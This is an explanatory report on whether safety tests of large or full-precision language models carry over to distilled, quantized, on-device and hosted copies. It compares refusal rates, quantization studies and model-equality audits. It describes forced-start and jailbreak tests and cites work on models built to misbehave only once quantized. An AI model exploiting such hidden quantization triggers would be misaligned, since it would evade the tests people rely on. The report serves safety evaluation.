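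OpenAI has published such results for at least one mini model, o4-mini, whose scores appear in the gpt-oss model card. GPT-5 is a less clear case because its system card focused on only some of the models in the product. Users whose requests go to a smaller fallback model need to know how that model behaves.

Outsiders can test closed models too. In the English tests above, o3-mini was by far the safest model, with 95% safe responses in the phishing test, while R1 and the model distilled from it had none. It also refused more harmless requests than any other model, about 7%. Small models are therefore not necessarily unsafe, and their behaviour depends heavily on how the developer trained them. However, tests of a hosted service measure the model together with any filters around it, as DeepSeek notes about the closed models in its own comparison. This is one reason to be careful when comparing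 o3-mini with models that researchers ran without a filter.

### Does a stronger model's test cover a weaker one?

Testing for dangerous capabilities is expensive, so developers often rely on results for a larger model. Google and Meta did this for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Lawmakers face a similar question, since EU rules include a category of "similarly safe" models and New York's law addresses distillation. The argument has four premises:

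1. Testers found out how much the larger model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it.
2. That level of ability was acceptable.
3. The smaller model is no better at the dangerous task.
4. A model that can do no more than another can cause no more harm.

If all four are true, the smaller model needs no tests of its own.

The first premise depends on the quality of the testing. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, so its result is a useful upper limit for weaker versions. DeepSeek's safety report for R1 consists of behavioural tests, which measure how often R1 gives unsafe answers but not how much those answers would help someone build a weapon. There is therefore no dangerous-capability result for R1 that could be applied to the models distilled from it.

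The second premise can fail when a developer releases a powerful model with special safeguards, such as filters for questions about biology. The small model may be no more dangerous than the powerful one and still be unsafe without those safeguards. The developer has to apply them to the small model too or show that it isn't dangerous enough to need them.

The third premise is usually reasonable, provided that the developer picks the right model for comparison. In the phishing test, Zhou and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 grade how skilfully each model manipulated its victim, on a scale from 0 to 5:

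| Model | Average | Persuasion | Rapport | Argumentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 1.61 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| 70B student | 1.96 | 2.31 | 1.68 | 1.91 |
| R1 (teacher) | 2.89 | 3.78 | 1.86 | 3.03 |

The student was more skilful than Llama, its starting model, but less skilful than R1, its teacher. Testing Llama would therefore have underestimated the student's skill, while testing R1 gave a correct upper limit. Both models attacked in almost every conversation, so a difference in willingness to attack probably explains little of the gap.

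A model's size is a poor substitute for comparing its abilities directly with those of a larger model. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o. On advanced science questions, it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. Because a small model with specialised training can beat a much larger one in its speciality, a developer should compare the two on the dangerous task itself. If the small model is clearly worse at that task, a few automated tests may be enough.

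The fourth premise is false for most everyday misuse, because harm also depends on whether the model agrees to help. If r is the refusal rate and c is the share of the remaining answers that are good enough to be useful, then the share of harmful requests that get useful help is

H = (1 − r) · c.

A large model that refused 98% of harmful requests and gave useful help with 90% of the rest would help with 1.8% of all harmful requests. A smaller sibling that refused 90% and gave useful help with only half of the rest would help with 5%, almost three times as many, though it is less capable. This wouldn't matter for a task that only the large model can do, but many harmful requests, such as for a threatening message or a simple scam, need little ability.

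The smaller gpt-oss model did worse than the larger one in most of OpenAI's safety tests, so results for the larger model alone would have made the smaller one look safer than it is. Among DeepSeek's distilled models in the Chinese test, the smallest gave the most harmful answers.

The low cost of running small models is another problem for the fourth premise. Suppose a scam message from the large model works 5% of the time and one from the small model 2% of the time, but the small model costs a tenth as much to run. For the same money, a scammer using the small model can send ten times as many messages and deceive four times as many people. This applies only where someone can fail many times with little consequence, which is true of spam but not of an attempt to make a biological weapon.

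A developer can therefore skip much of the work of testing a smaller model for dangerous capabilities if a stronger model has already been tested. It still needs to test the smaller model's refusals, but those tests take much less work. DeepSeek's own test set has 1,120 questions. Running it on all six distilled models would have taken 6,720 answers, fewer than the 9,330 questions DeepSeek used to test R1 in 50 languages.

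## Closed models: on-device versions and the precision used by hosted services

DeepSeek published no safety results for its distilled models, but anyone can download and test them. Outsiders can't do this with closed models. A phone owner gets whatever compressed model the manufacturer installed, and a customer of a hosted service can't see which weights produce the answers. Apple has published the precision of its 2025 models and some quality scores, but no safety figures. Google has published less about Gemini Nano, its model for Android phones. Researchers have developed a statistical test that can detect changes to a hosted model, but it requires a trustworthy original for comparison.

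### Apple's 2-bit model

Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), covers the two language models behind Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. One has about 3 billion weights and runs on the device, where app developers can also use it. The other runs on Apple's servers.

Apple compresses most of the on-device model to 2 bits per weight with QAT. At 16 bits, 3 billion weights would take up 6 GB, and at 2 bits they take up 0.75 GB. During training, the software replaces a table of weights W with

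W̃ = s · (clamp(round(W / s + z), q_min, q_max) − z), with s = f · max|W| / q_max.

The term z shifts the levels, and "clamp" moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Training adjusts the new factor, f, for each table. An f below 1 clamps the largest weights and makes the steps finer for the others. Apple also found that training ran more smoothly with the levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 than with −2, −1, 0 and 1.

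The five invented weights from the earlier 4-bit example would come out like this with Apple's four levels:

| Original weight | In use with f = 1 | In use with f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.64 |
| 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Cutting off the largest weight lowers the total squared error by about 30%, but the errors are still large. The smallest weight becomes five times its original size because none of the levels is zero.

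Apple relies on training to make up for this. Its QAT repeats the stages of the original model's training, with fewer steps. Apple then freezes the compressed weights and trains small LoRA adapters on the same kinds of data, much as Meta did for its QLoRA models. If the QAT stages included the examples that taught the original model to refuse, the 2-bit model was also trained to refuse.

Apple reports two benchmarks before and after compression, MMLU for general knowledge and IFEval for following instructions:

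| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device, original | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server, original | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

The loss of about 3 points on the device is modest for such heavy compression. But when Apple compares its on-device model with other companies' models, it uses an MMLU score of 67.85, which matches the uncompressed original. That puts Apple ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, at 66.37, but the compressed model on people's phones scored 64.4 and would be behind. The rivals' scores are presumably for uncompressed models too, which makes the comparison fair, though it doesn't cover the version Apple ships.

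Apple was more precise about its human ratings. A note under the chart marks the two comparisons in which raters judged the compressed model, against a 4-bit build of Qwen-3-4B and against Google's Gemma 3n E4B. Apple also revised the charts in its earlier announcement to match the model versions in the report (Apple, 2025). The company evidently tracks which version produced each quality result.

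### Which version Apple tested for safety

In the safety section, Apple writes that it assessed both the models and each feature that uses them before release. For the models, it combined automatic grading with ratings by people inside and outside the company. The test prompts asked for summaries, answers or ideas on sensitive subjects, which Apple sorts into 6 categories and 58 subcategories. Apple does not report the refusal rate, the share of harmful answers or the numerical precision of the models it tested.

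The feature tests probably involved the compressed model, because a feature that runs on a phone uses the 2-bit weights. The tests of the model itself could have come before or after compression. Apple's framework for app developers also filters harmful requests and answers, which would limit the damage from weaker refusals.

Apple may have published more safety evidence for an earlier model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside review, mentions response rates to hostile prompts and human ratings of harmful output in an Apple report. Apple's 2025 report contains neither, so the reviewers presumably used the earlier one. They still gave Apple no credit for its internal red-teaming, because Apple had not named the risks its testers covered.

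### Apple's 2026 models

In June 2026 Apple announced five successors, built with Google. Two run on devices: AFM 3 Core, again with 3 billion weights, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion. Apple writes that QAT compressed its models "substantially while maintaining high accuracy". It disclosed less than in 2025, giving neither the number of bits nor any score from before compression. On safety, Apple describes filters and red-teaming in many languages and claims "significant progress", but gives no figure. It promised a technical report for later that summer.

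According to *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026), Apple had still not published a model card for Core Advanced by late October. Apple's licence forbids reverse-engineering the software, so Simon measured what he could from outside on a MacBook Pro. The model's 20 billion weights are stored in a 4.95 GB file, or about 2 bits per weight.

Anyone with a suitable Mac can send the model prompts from the command line, so outsiders could count how many harmful requests it declines. But they couldn't attribute the result to the model alone. Simon found a list of banned output tokens and two separate safety models of 300 million weights each, which, judging by their names, screen requests. As with gpt-oss, there is no public 16-bit version for comparison.

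Core Advanced is also difficult to test because it doesn't always run with the same weights. A Mac or phone keeps the whole model in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion weights into memory at a time. The number depends on the task, and the choice of weights depends on the prompt. Apple specifies that it used the 1-billion setting for its voice and dictation results. Safety results would also need to specify the setting, because the model may refuse different requests with 1 billion weights than with 4 billion.

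### Gemini Nano

Gemini Nano is available on over 140 million Android devices, according to Google (2026). The review *On-Device Language Models* (2024) describes it as distilled from larger Gemini models and then quantized to 4 bits. A safety test of a larger Gemini model therefore doesn't test the weights that run on the phone.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, says that the company runs safety policy evaluations on every post-trained checkpoint it releases into its products, but runs dangerous-capability tests only on checkpoints with greater or new capabilities. Whether the safety policy evaluations cover the 4-bit weights shipped as Nano depends on what Google counts as a checkpoint. If it counts the 4-bit weights as one, it tested what it shipped. If a checkpoint is the model at the end of post-training, before its weights are rounded, Google could follow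 its rule and test only the higher-precision version.

The next generation is easier to study indirectly because it is based on models with public weights. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that the Fast version of Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 E2B and the Full version on E4B. But Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* promises "additional performance optimizations" in Nano 4 and doesn't list them. They may include a different kind of quantization, so a test of the public E2B files would examine a model that is closely related to the phone's but might not behave identically.

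Google also adjusts Nano for individual features. For each supported language, Google (2025) tests features such as summaries with human raters, automatic raters and statistical measures. Where the quality is too low, it trains a LoRA adapter for that feature. In those cases, a user's answer comes from both the base model and the adapter, and both can change with an update. Google describes this process as a quality check. For safety, Google's *Gemini Nano* refers developers to the filters in AICore, the part of Android that runs the model.

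### Precision on company servers

Compression saves providers money even on hosted models, which don't have to fit on a phone. Apple is unusually open about its compression. It stores its 2025 server model in ASTC, a format for compressing images in computer graphics, because Apple's chips can unpack it with almost no overhead. Each block of 36 weights takes up 128 bits, or 3.56 bits per weight. The format can't hold negative numbers as Apple uses it, so Apple subtracts the smallest value in each block and stores that value separately in 16 bits. This brings the total to (128 + 16) / 36 = 4 bits per weight.

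Apple compressed the server model after training. It limited the loss of quality by moving the most important components of the weights into LoRA adapters before compression, and it trained the adapters further. The benchmark scores barely changed. The report has no safety figure for this model either, before or after compression.

Documentation for other hosted models may not even specify which checkpoint customers get. In its system card for o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, OpenAI warned that results for the production model might vary slightly with system updates and final parameters. Google's 2023 rule of testing every released checkpoint is stricter, but a provider can serve the same checkpoint at 16, 8 or 4 bits, so the tests may not cover the precision customers use. To rule this out, a system card would have to state the precision in use and whether the developer repeats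 its safety tests when the precision changes.

### Anthropic's degraded responses in 2025

In August 2025 users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Customers sometimes suspect that providers switch to a cheaper version at busy times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies this: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The company blamed three bugs:

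- **Routing.** Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- **Corrupted output.** A faulty setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- **Token selection.** A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for Google's TPU chips, sometimes removed the most likely tokens from consideration.

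The third bug came from numerical precision. Claude calculated next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler carried out some operations in 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. Removing the workaround in August 2025 exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

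A fault like this could affect refusals even though the weights stay the same. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "I can't" 95% of the time. If the software drops the first token of that phrase, the answer will come from the remaining 5%, which may mostly be answers that comply with the request. Anthropic doesn't report that this happened, and its account includes no safety results.

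It does describe how the company checks changes to its servers. Engineers normally run benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and try a change on a small group first. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average. If the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points on the 0.8% of requests that went to the wrong servers, the overall rate would fall by only 0.08 points, far too little to detect with 1,000 test prompts. The effect would have been much larger for some users, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

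Anthropic's denial covers deliberate cuts in quality to cope with demand, but not the precision of the stored weights. A provider that served an 8-bit copy and considered it just as good as the original could truthfully make the same statement, though nothing in the account suggests that Anthropic does this. Afterwards the company announced more sensitive tests and said it would continuously evaluate quality on the systems that customers use.

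### Detecting a changed model from outside

A customer can't inspect the weights behind a hosted service, but can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. A single pair of answers proves little, since language models choose their words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) therefore treats the question as a statistical test of two samples:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the reference weights, several times each.
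2. Software measures how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two.
3. It pools all the answers, divides them at random into two new groups and measures again. It repeats this many times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions show a difference as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service is not running the reference model as published.

The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

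MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are answers from the reference, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is the average over pairs, and k is the similarity of two answers. Suppose the reference begins its reply to a certain prompt with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the service does so 70% and 30% of the time. Let k be 1 if two replies begin alike and 0 otherwise. Then the three averages are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.66, and MMD² is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08. If the two models were the same, it would be 0. With 100 replies from each side, chance would produce such a gap well under 1% of the time. With ten, the test would usually miss it, so testers combine many prompts.

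The researchers first tried the test on models that had been altered in known ways, such as by quantization. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. Those services may have changed since. A positive result doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantization, further training or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written).

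Developers of open models have an interest in such checks, because a badly run copy damages their reputation. In 2025 Moonshot AI began publishing comparisons of outside companies that host its Kimi models. It checks whether the hosted models call software tools at the same points as on its own service, and in a valid format. These checks can expose a faulty set-up, but they don't measure refusals.

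At least one later audit has included harmful requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. The researchers compared answers from three of these services, covering eight model configurations in total, with those of the official models. The prompts came from a mathematics test, a science test and two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's on both the mathematics and the science questions. The researchers warn that passing this comparison doesn't certify a service, since it covers only the prompts they sampled.

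Even with harmful prompts, the equality test measures whether a service's answers differ from the official model's, not whether they are safe. A service can fail by refusing either more or less often than the official model. To assess safety, auditors also have to score the answers, as Agarwal did for two hosted versions of Kimi K3. Running the equality test and scoring safety on the same answers would take little extra work.

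For closed models, the bigger obstacle is that outsiders have no reference answers from the safety-tested checkpoint. They can save a large sample of answers on the day a model comes out and compare later answers with it. This could reveal a change after release, but not whether the released model differed from the checkpoint from the start. Only the developer can compare the two directly. It could run the equality test between that checkpoint and each type of server it uses, with harmful requests among the prompts, and publish the result without releasing any weights.

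## Whether a safety result for the original model holds for its 4-bit copy

A developer that lists the original model's safety results on the model card of a 4-bit copy assumes that the copy refuses the same requests. Two studies tested this assumption on small open models. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that some 4-bit copies refused far fewer harmful requests although their quality scores hardly changed. Kaya (2026) used stricter controls and found smaller changes. In one case, the model became more reluctant to answer after quantization.

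### Quality scores and refusals in 51 combinations

Teams often check a compressed model's text quality first and test its safety later or not at all. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, examined whether good quality scores justify skipping the safety tests. The study covered six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and phi-2. Kadadekar tested them in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to about 2.5 bits per weight, and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. This gave 51 combinations of model and format, including six baselines.

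Each combination received about 735 prompts for quality, such as summaries and programming tasks, and 468 for safety. The safety prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions that test for bias and false beliefs. The main quality measure, BERTScore, measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference text.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if

ΔQ ≥ −2 and ΔR ≤ −10,

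where ΔQ is the change in BERTScore and ΔR the change in the refusal rate, both in percentage points from the baseline. A team that looked only at quality would probably approve such a build. Nine builds met the rule, with refusals down by 12 to 68 points. A tenth narrowly missed it because its BERTScore had fallen by 2.12 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Llama 3.2 1B had the largest falls, 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while its BERTScore rose by more than 8 points in both builds.

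Kadadekar also compared quality measures with safety measures, in 36 pairs. For every pair, the two scores tended to move together in some models and in opposite directions in others. For example, BERTScore and refusals moved together in three models and in opposite directions in the other three, so a team can't use a change in BERTScore as a general warning sign.

### Keyword counts and different software

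The refusal figures above are keyword counts, according to the project's longer report, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which has not gone through peer review. Software searched each answer for about 15 phrases typical of refusals and missed others, including "I can't". An AI judge, usually Google's Gemma 3 12B, also labelled the answers and generally found more refusals. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

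| Build | Refusals by keyword count | Refusals by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| Q3_K_S (about 3.5 bits) | 80.0% | 96.4% |
| Q2_K (about 2.5 bits) | 36.8% | 97.7% |
| AWQ | 31.8% | 62.6% |
| GPTQ | 25.5% | 55.7% |

The rate measured by the judge also fell sharply for AWQ and GPTQ, but by 37 and 44 points rather than the 62 and 68 measured by keyword count. For Q2_K, the keyword count fell by 57 points but the judged rate by only 2. Kadadekar found that refusals in the affected builds tend to begin with more varied phrases, so a fixed list of phrases probably misses more of them.

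The judged figures also weaken the case for the two GGUF builds among the nine hidden dangers, the Q3_K_S version of Llama 3.2 1B and the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5 7B. In both, the judged refusal rate fell by less than 4 points, and the rule requires a drop of 10.

Kadadekar had a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that no build on the list changed category. But agreement between two AI judges doesn't validate the keyword counts. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, from the same project, reports a kappa of 0.013 between automatic classifiers and AI judges on direct harmful requests, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

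Another weakness of the AWQ and GPTQ results is that Kadadekar ran those builds in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, but ran the baselines and the GGUF builds in Ollama. Banterhearts states that the prompt templates were the same, but any remaining difference between the two programs would look like an effect of quantization.

The quality scores are somewhat suspicious. With GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B gained 27 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text reappears in the model's answer, and rounding shouldn't improve a model that much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to full answers to harmful requests in place of short refusals, but Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks, where a model has little to refuse. Running the 16-bit model in Transformers too would show how much of the change comes from the software.

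Q4_K_M did best among the 4-bit formats. The judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in all six models. The refusal rate based on keywords was less stable. In Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 76.4% to 66.4%, although the judged rate was 100% both times. After combining all the checks, Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds and advises against approving the format without testing each model.

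The study has no human labels and covers only single English prompts and models with up to about 7 billion weights. By Banterhearts' own calculation, the refusal test can reliably detect only drops of 18.3 points or more. Three of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds had smaller drops.

### Paired comparison and the 8-bit control

Kaya studied only three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but took more care to separate real changes from chance. Kaya pre-registered the study by writing down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, which makes it harder to try many comparisons and report only the striking ones. Kaya kept the dated plan in a private repository and offers its history on request, which gives outsiders less assurance than a public registry would.

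Every comparison is paired: both builds answer the same prompts, and Kaya counts the prompts on which they differ. Let b be the number of prompts where only the original complied, c the number where only the copy complied, and n the number of all prompts. Then

shift = (c − b) / n and churn = (b + c) / n.

The shift is the change in the compliance rate, and the churn is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama complied with 54 that the 4-bit copy did not, and the copy complied with 13 that the original did not. The shift is −41/400, or about −10.3 points, and the churn is 67/400, or about 17%.

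If quantization had no effect on the rate, each of the 67 changed labels would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur about once in two million tries. Pairing the answers also narrows the margin of error, which would have been about 1.7 times as wide if the two sets of 400 answers had been treated as unrelated.

The other safeguard is an 8-bit copy of each model. With 256 levels per weight instead of 16, such a copy predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, so it shows how much answers change when almost nothing is wrong. Except in one check with random sampling, Kaya had the models pick the most likely token at every step, and repeated runs of the same weights then gave identical text. But one slightly different probability can change an early token, and the rest of the answer follows from that. These are the results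 for 562 harmful requests where Kaya supplied the first words of the answer:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy: answers identical to the original's | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| 8-bit copy: labels changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit copy: shift (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit copy: labels changed | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit copy: shift (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

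None of the 8-bit shifts differed significantly from zero. The 4-bit Llama got a different label from the original on almost one request in five, yet its overall rate was the same. Two runs of the original Llama with random sampling differed just as often, on 18.9% of requests. A tester who found a few requests that the original refused and the 4-bit copy answered would therefore learn very little about quantization.

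Other work confirms that single answers are unstable. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four full models with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts, the model refused in some runs and complied in others.

### Opposite changes in two models

Kaya's main test looked for weakened refusals where they should be easiest to find. Models usually settle on a refusal in their first few words, so Kaya used a forced start, writing the first eight tokens of a compliant answer into the reply and letting the model continue. The tokens came from a copy of the same model without its refusals.

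According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of the requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, a rise of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of answers by hand, without knowing which build wrote which answer. These labels gave a rise of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (interval 6.0 to 33.4).

One reason for the gap is that Kaya cut off all answers at 128 tokens. The judge tended to count mainly answers that already contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted those that had clearly begun to provide it.

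The larger figure, 19.4 points, also depends heavily on a few answers. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had found only one answer harmful, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had found neither harmful. Each of those 25 represents almost 16 requests, so one of them can change the result by 2.8 points. The 101 split pairs account for only 4.4 of the 19.4 points, and the rest comes from the small samples. Llama Guard 3, used as another judge, gave a rise of 11.0 points. There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-3B became easier to misuse, but the size of the change is uncertain.

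A forced start is not a realistic attack on a downloaded model, because the attacker could remove the refusals altogether. But Kaya also found a small change without a forced start. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 9 of the 562 requests (1.6%) at 16 bits and 24 (4.3%) at 4 bits. The increase remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

In the free-start test, the models received jailbreak prompts and began their own answers. Kaya explored the question on 200 prompts, then tested the result on 400 new ones. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the new prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits (95% confidence interval for the drop: 6.2 to 14.0 points). The 8-bit copy's compliance rate did not change significantly.

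The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Kaya had not registered this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence. The refusal rate on plainly safe requests hardly changed. A developer that tested only harmful prompts would have recorded the 4-bit copy as an improvement, although it would now refuse some legitimate requests.

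Qwen3-4B's results show why the new prompts were necessary. On the first 200 prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original, which looked like a clear loss of safety. On the 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. The copy's forced-start result was not significant either. There are still hints that the copy became more compliant, including a 3.8-point increase on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests.

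### The size and pattern of the rounding error

Any change to a model's weights might disturb its refusals. If so, the amount of rounding in a 4-bit copy would be enough to change its behavior, and every 4-bit build of the same model should shift in roughly the same direction. Alternatively, the result might depend on which weights rounding raises and which it lowers.

To find out, Kaya made models with fake rounding errors of the same size as the real ones. If W is the table of original weights and E the rounding error, the 4-bit copy calculates with W + E. Kaya compared it with a mirror version, W − E, in which every error has the opposite sign. Other versions contained the same errors in shuffled order or random noise of equal size. Applied to the five invented weights from the example of 4-bit rounding, the method gives:

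| Original | Rounded | Mirror | Shuffled | Half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.84 | −0.80 |
| 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.585 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.315 |
| −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.28 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Kaya ran these versions on the two models that had shifted, each in the test where it had done so:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks (points) |
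|---|---|---|
| Mirror of the error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random error (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The behaviour changes almost in proportion to the actual rounding error and appears to reverse when the error is reversed. Disturbances of the same size but a different pattern have an average effect close to zero. The direction of each shift therefore depends on the specific rounding error, so another build of the same model, with different errors, may shift the other way or not at all.

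The result is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. Both mirror versions differ significantly from the real 4-bit copy, but neither differs significantly from the original. For Llama, the individual fake errors produced shifts ranging from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions alone averaged about half the real shift. Kaya used only six fake errors per model, so the results give only a rough idea of what an arbitrary disturbance would do.

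Someone can also exploit the dependence on specific errors. Kaya cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which Egashira and colleagues built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. Testing the original model would not reveal the manipulation.

### Bit width, perplexity and internal measurements

If the pattern of the error matters, the number of bits should be a poor guide to safety. Kaya's comparison of several builds supports this. In the next table, the perplexity columns give the rise on the original's own answers to 200 harmless prompts. Bold marks shifts that chance is unlikely to explain:

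| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: perplexity | Qwen2.5-3B: forced-start shift | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: jailbreak shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0% | +0.7 | 0% | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | Not comparable | −1.2 | Not comparable | +2.5 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +8% | **+4.8** | +3% | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | Excluded | +4% | **−5.2** |
| Plain rounding | 4.50 | +15% | **+6.2** | +4% | **−10.3** |
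| MXFP4 | 4.25 | +30% | −0.7 | +7% | **−16.0** |

Llama's AWQ and plainly rounded builds have the same number of bits per weight and almost the same perplexity, but only the plainly rounded one shifted. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 raised perplexity the most but didn't change the forced-start result. The extra bits in Q4_K_M don't explain its good results, because a plainly rounded build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.00 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points.

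The version of Llama with half the real quantization error shows most clearly that perplexity can miss changes in safety behavior. Its perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, too little for most quality checks to detect, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points.

The same problem can occur in larger models and without any change to the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with up to 72 billion weights after quantizing the cache, the data a model keeps about the ongoing conversation. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Xu and colleagues found no number of bits that was safe for every model. Companies commonly quantize the cache on their servers, so a hosted model can refuse less even if its weights are the ones the developer tested.

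Kadadekar and Kaya also both examined whether measurements of a model's internal state could replace testing its refusals directly. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on one direction in that internal state, meaning one combination of the model's intermediate values. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, this direction stayed nearly the same as in the originals, even where refusals had fallen sharply. Kaya found 4-bit builds whose internal state had moved along the direction without any change in behaviour. A developer therefore can't use either measurement to determine whether a build still refuses.

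Kadadekar had more success with a score based on how the opening words of refusals change. The score flagged all ten builds on the list for testing and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds. But Kadadekar tuned it on the same builds, and it needs recalibration for other set-ups. To calculate the score, a team must also collect a model's answers to harmful requests, which is much of the work of a safety test.

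### Why the results differ

Llama 3.2 3B appears in both studies, so their results for it can be set side by side. Kadadekar's figures are the changes in refusals according to the AI judge, and Kaya's are the changes in compliance with jailbreaks:

| Build | Refusals in Kadadekar's test (points) | Compliance in Kaya's test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | −21.8 | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.0 | +2.5 |

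Kadadekar and Kaya both found little change with Q4_K_M, but with GPTQ the model became less cautious in one study and more cautious in the other. Builds with the same name had different weights in the two studies. Kadadekar made them with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, using one scale factor for every 128 weights, while Kaya used Apple's MLX software and one scale factor for every 64. Kaya found that such differences can be enough to change the result.

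The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. In Kadadekar's test, the judge counted the original Llama as refusing 100% of the harmful requests, so the copies could not score better. In Kaya's test, the original complied with 45% of the jailbreaks, so a copy could comply with more or fewer.

Faulty builds may account for some of the worst results. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity about 11,000 times that of the original, and Kaya excluded it. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as refusals, possibly for a similar reason. The builds classed as hidden dangers are less likely to be faulty, since their quality scores held up. The change from Ollama to Transformers is the more obvious thing to check for them.

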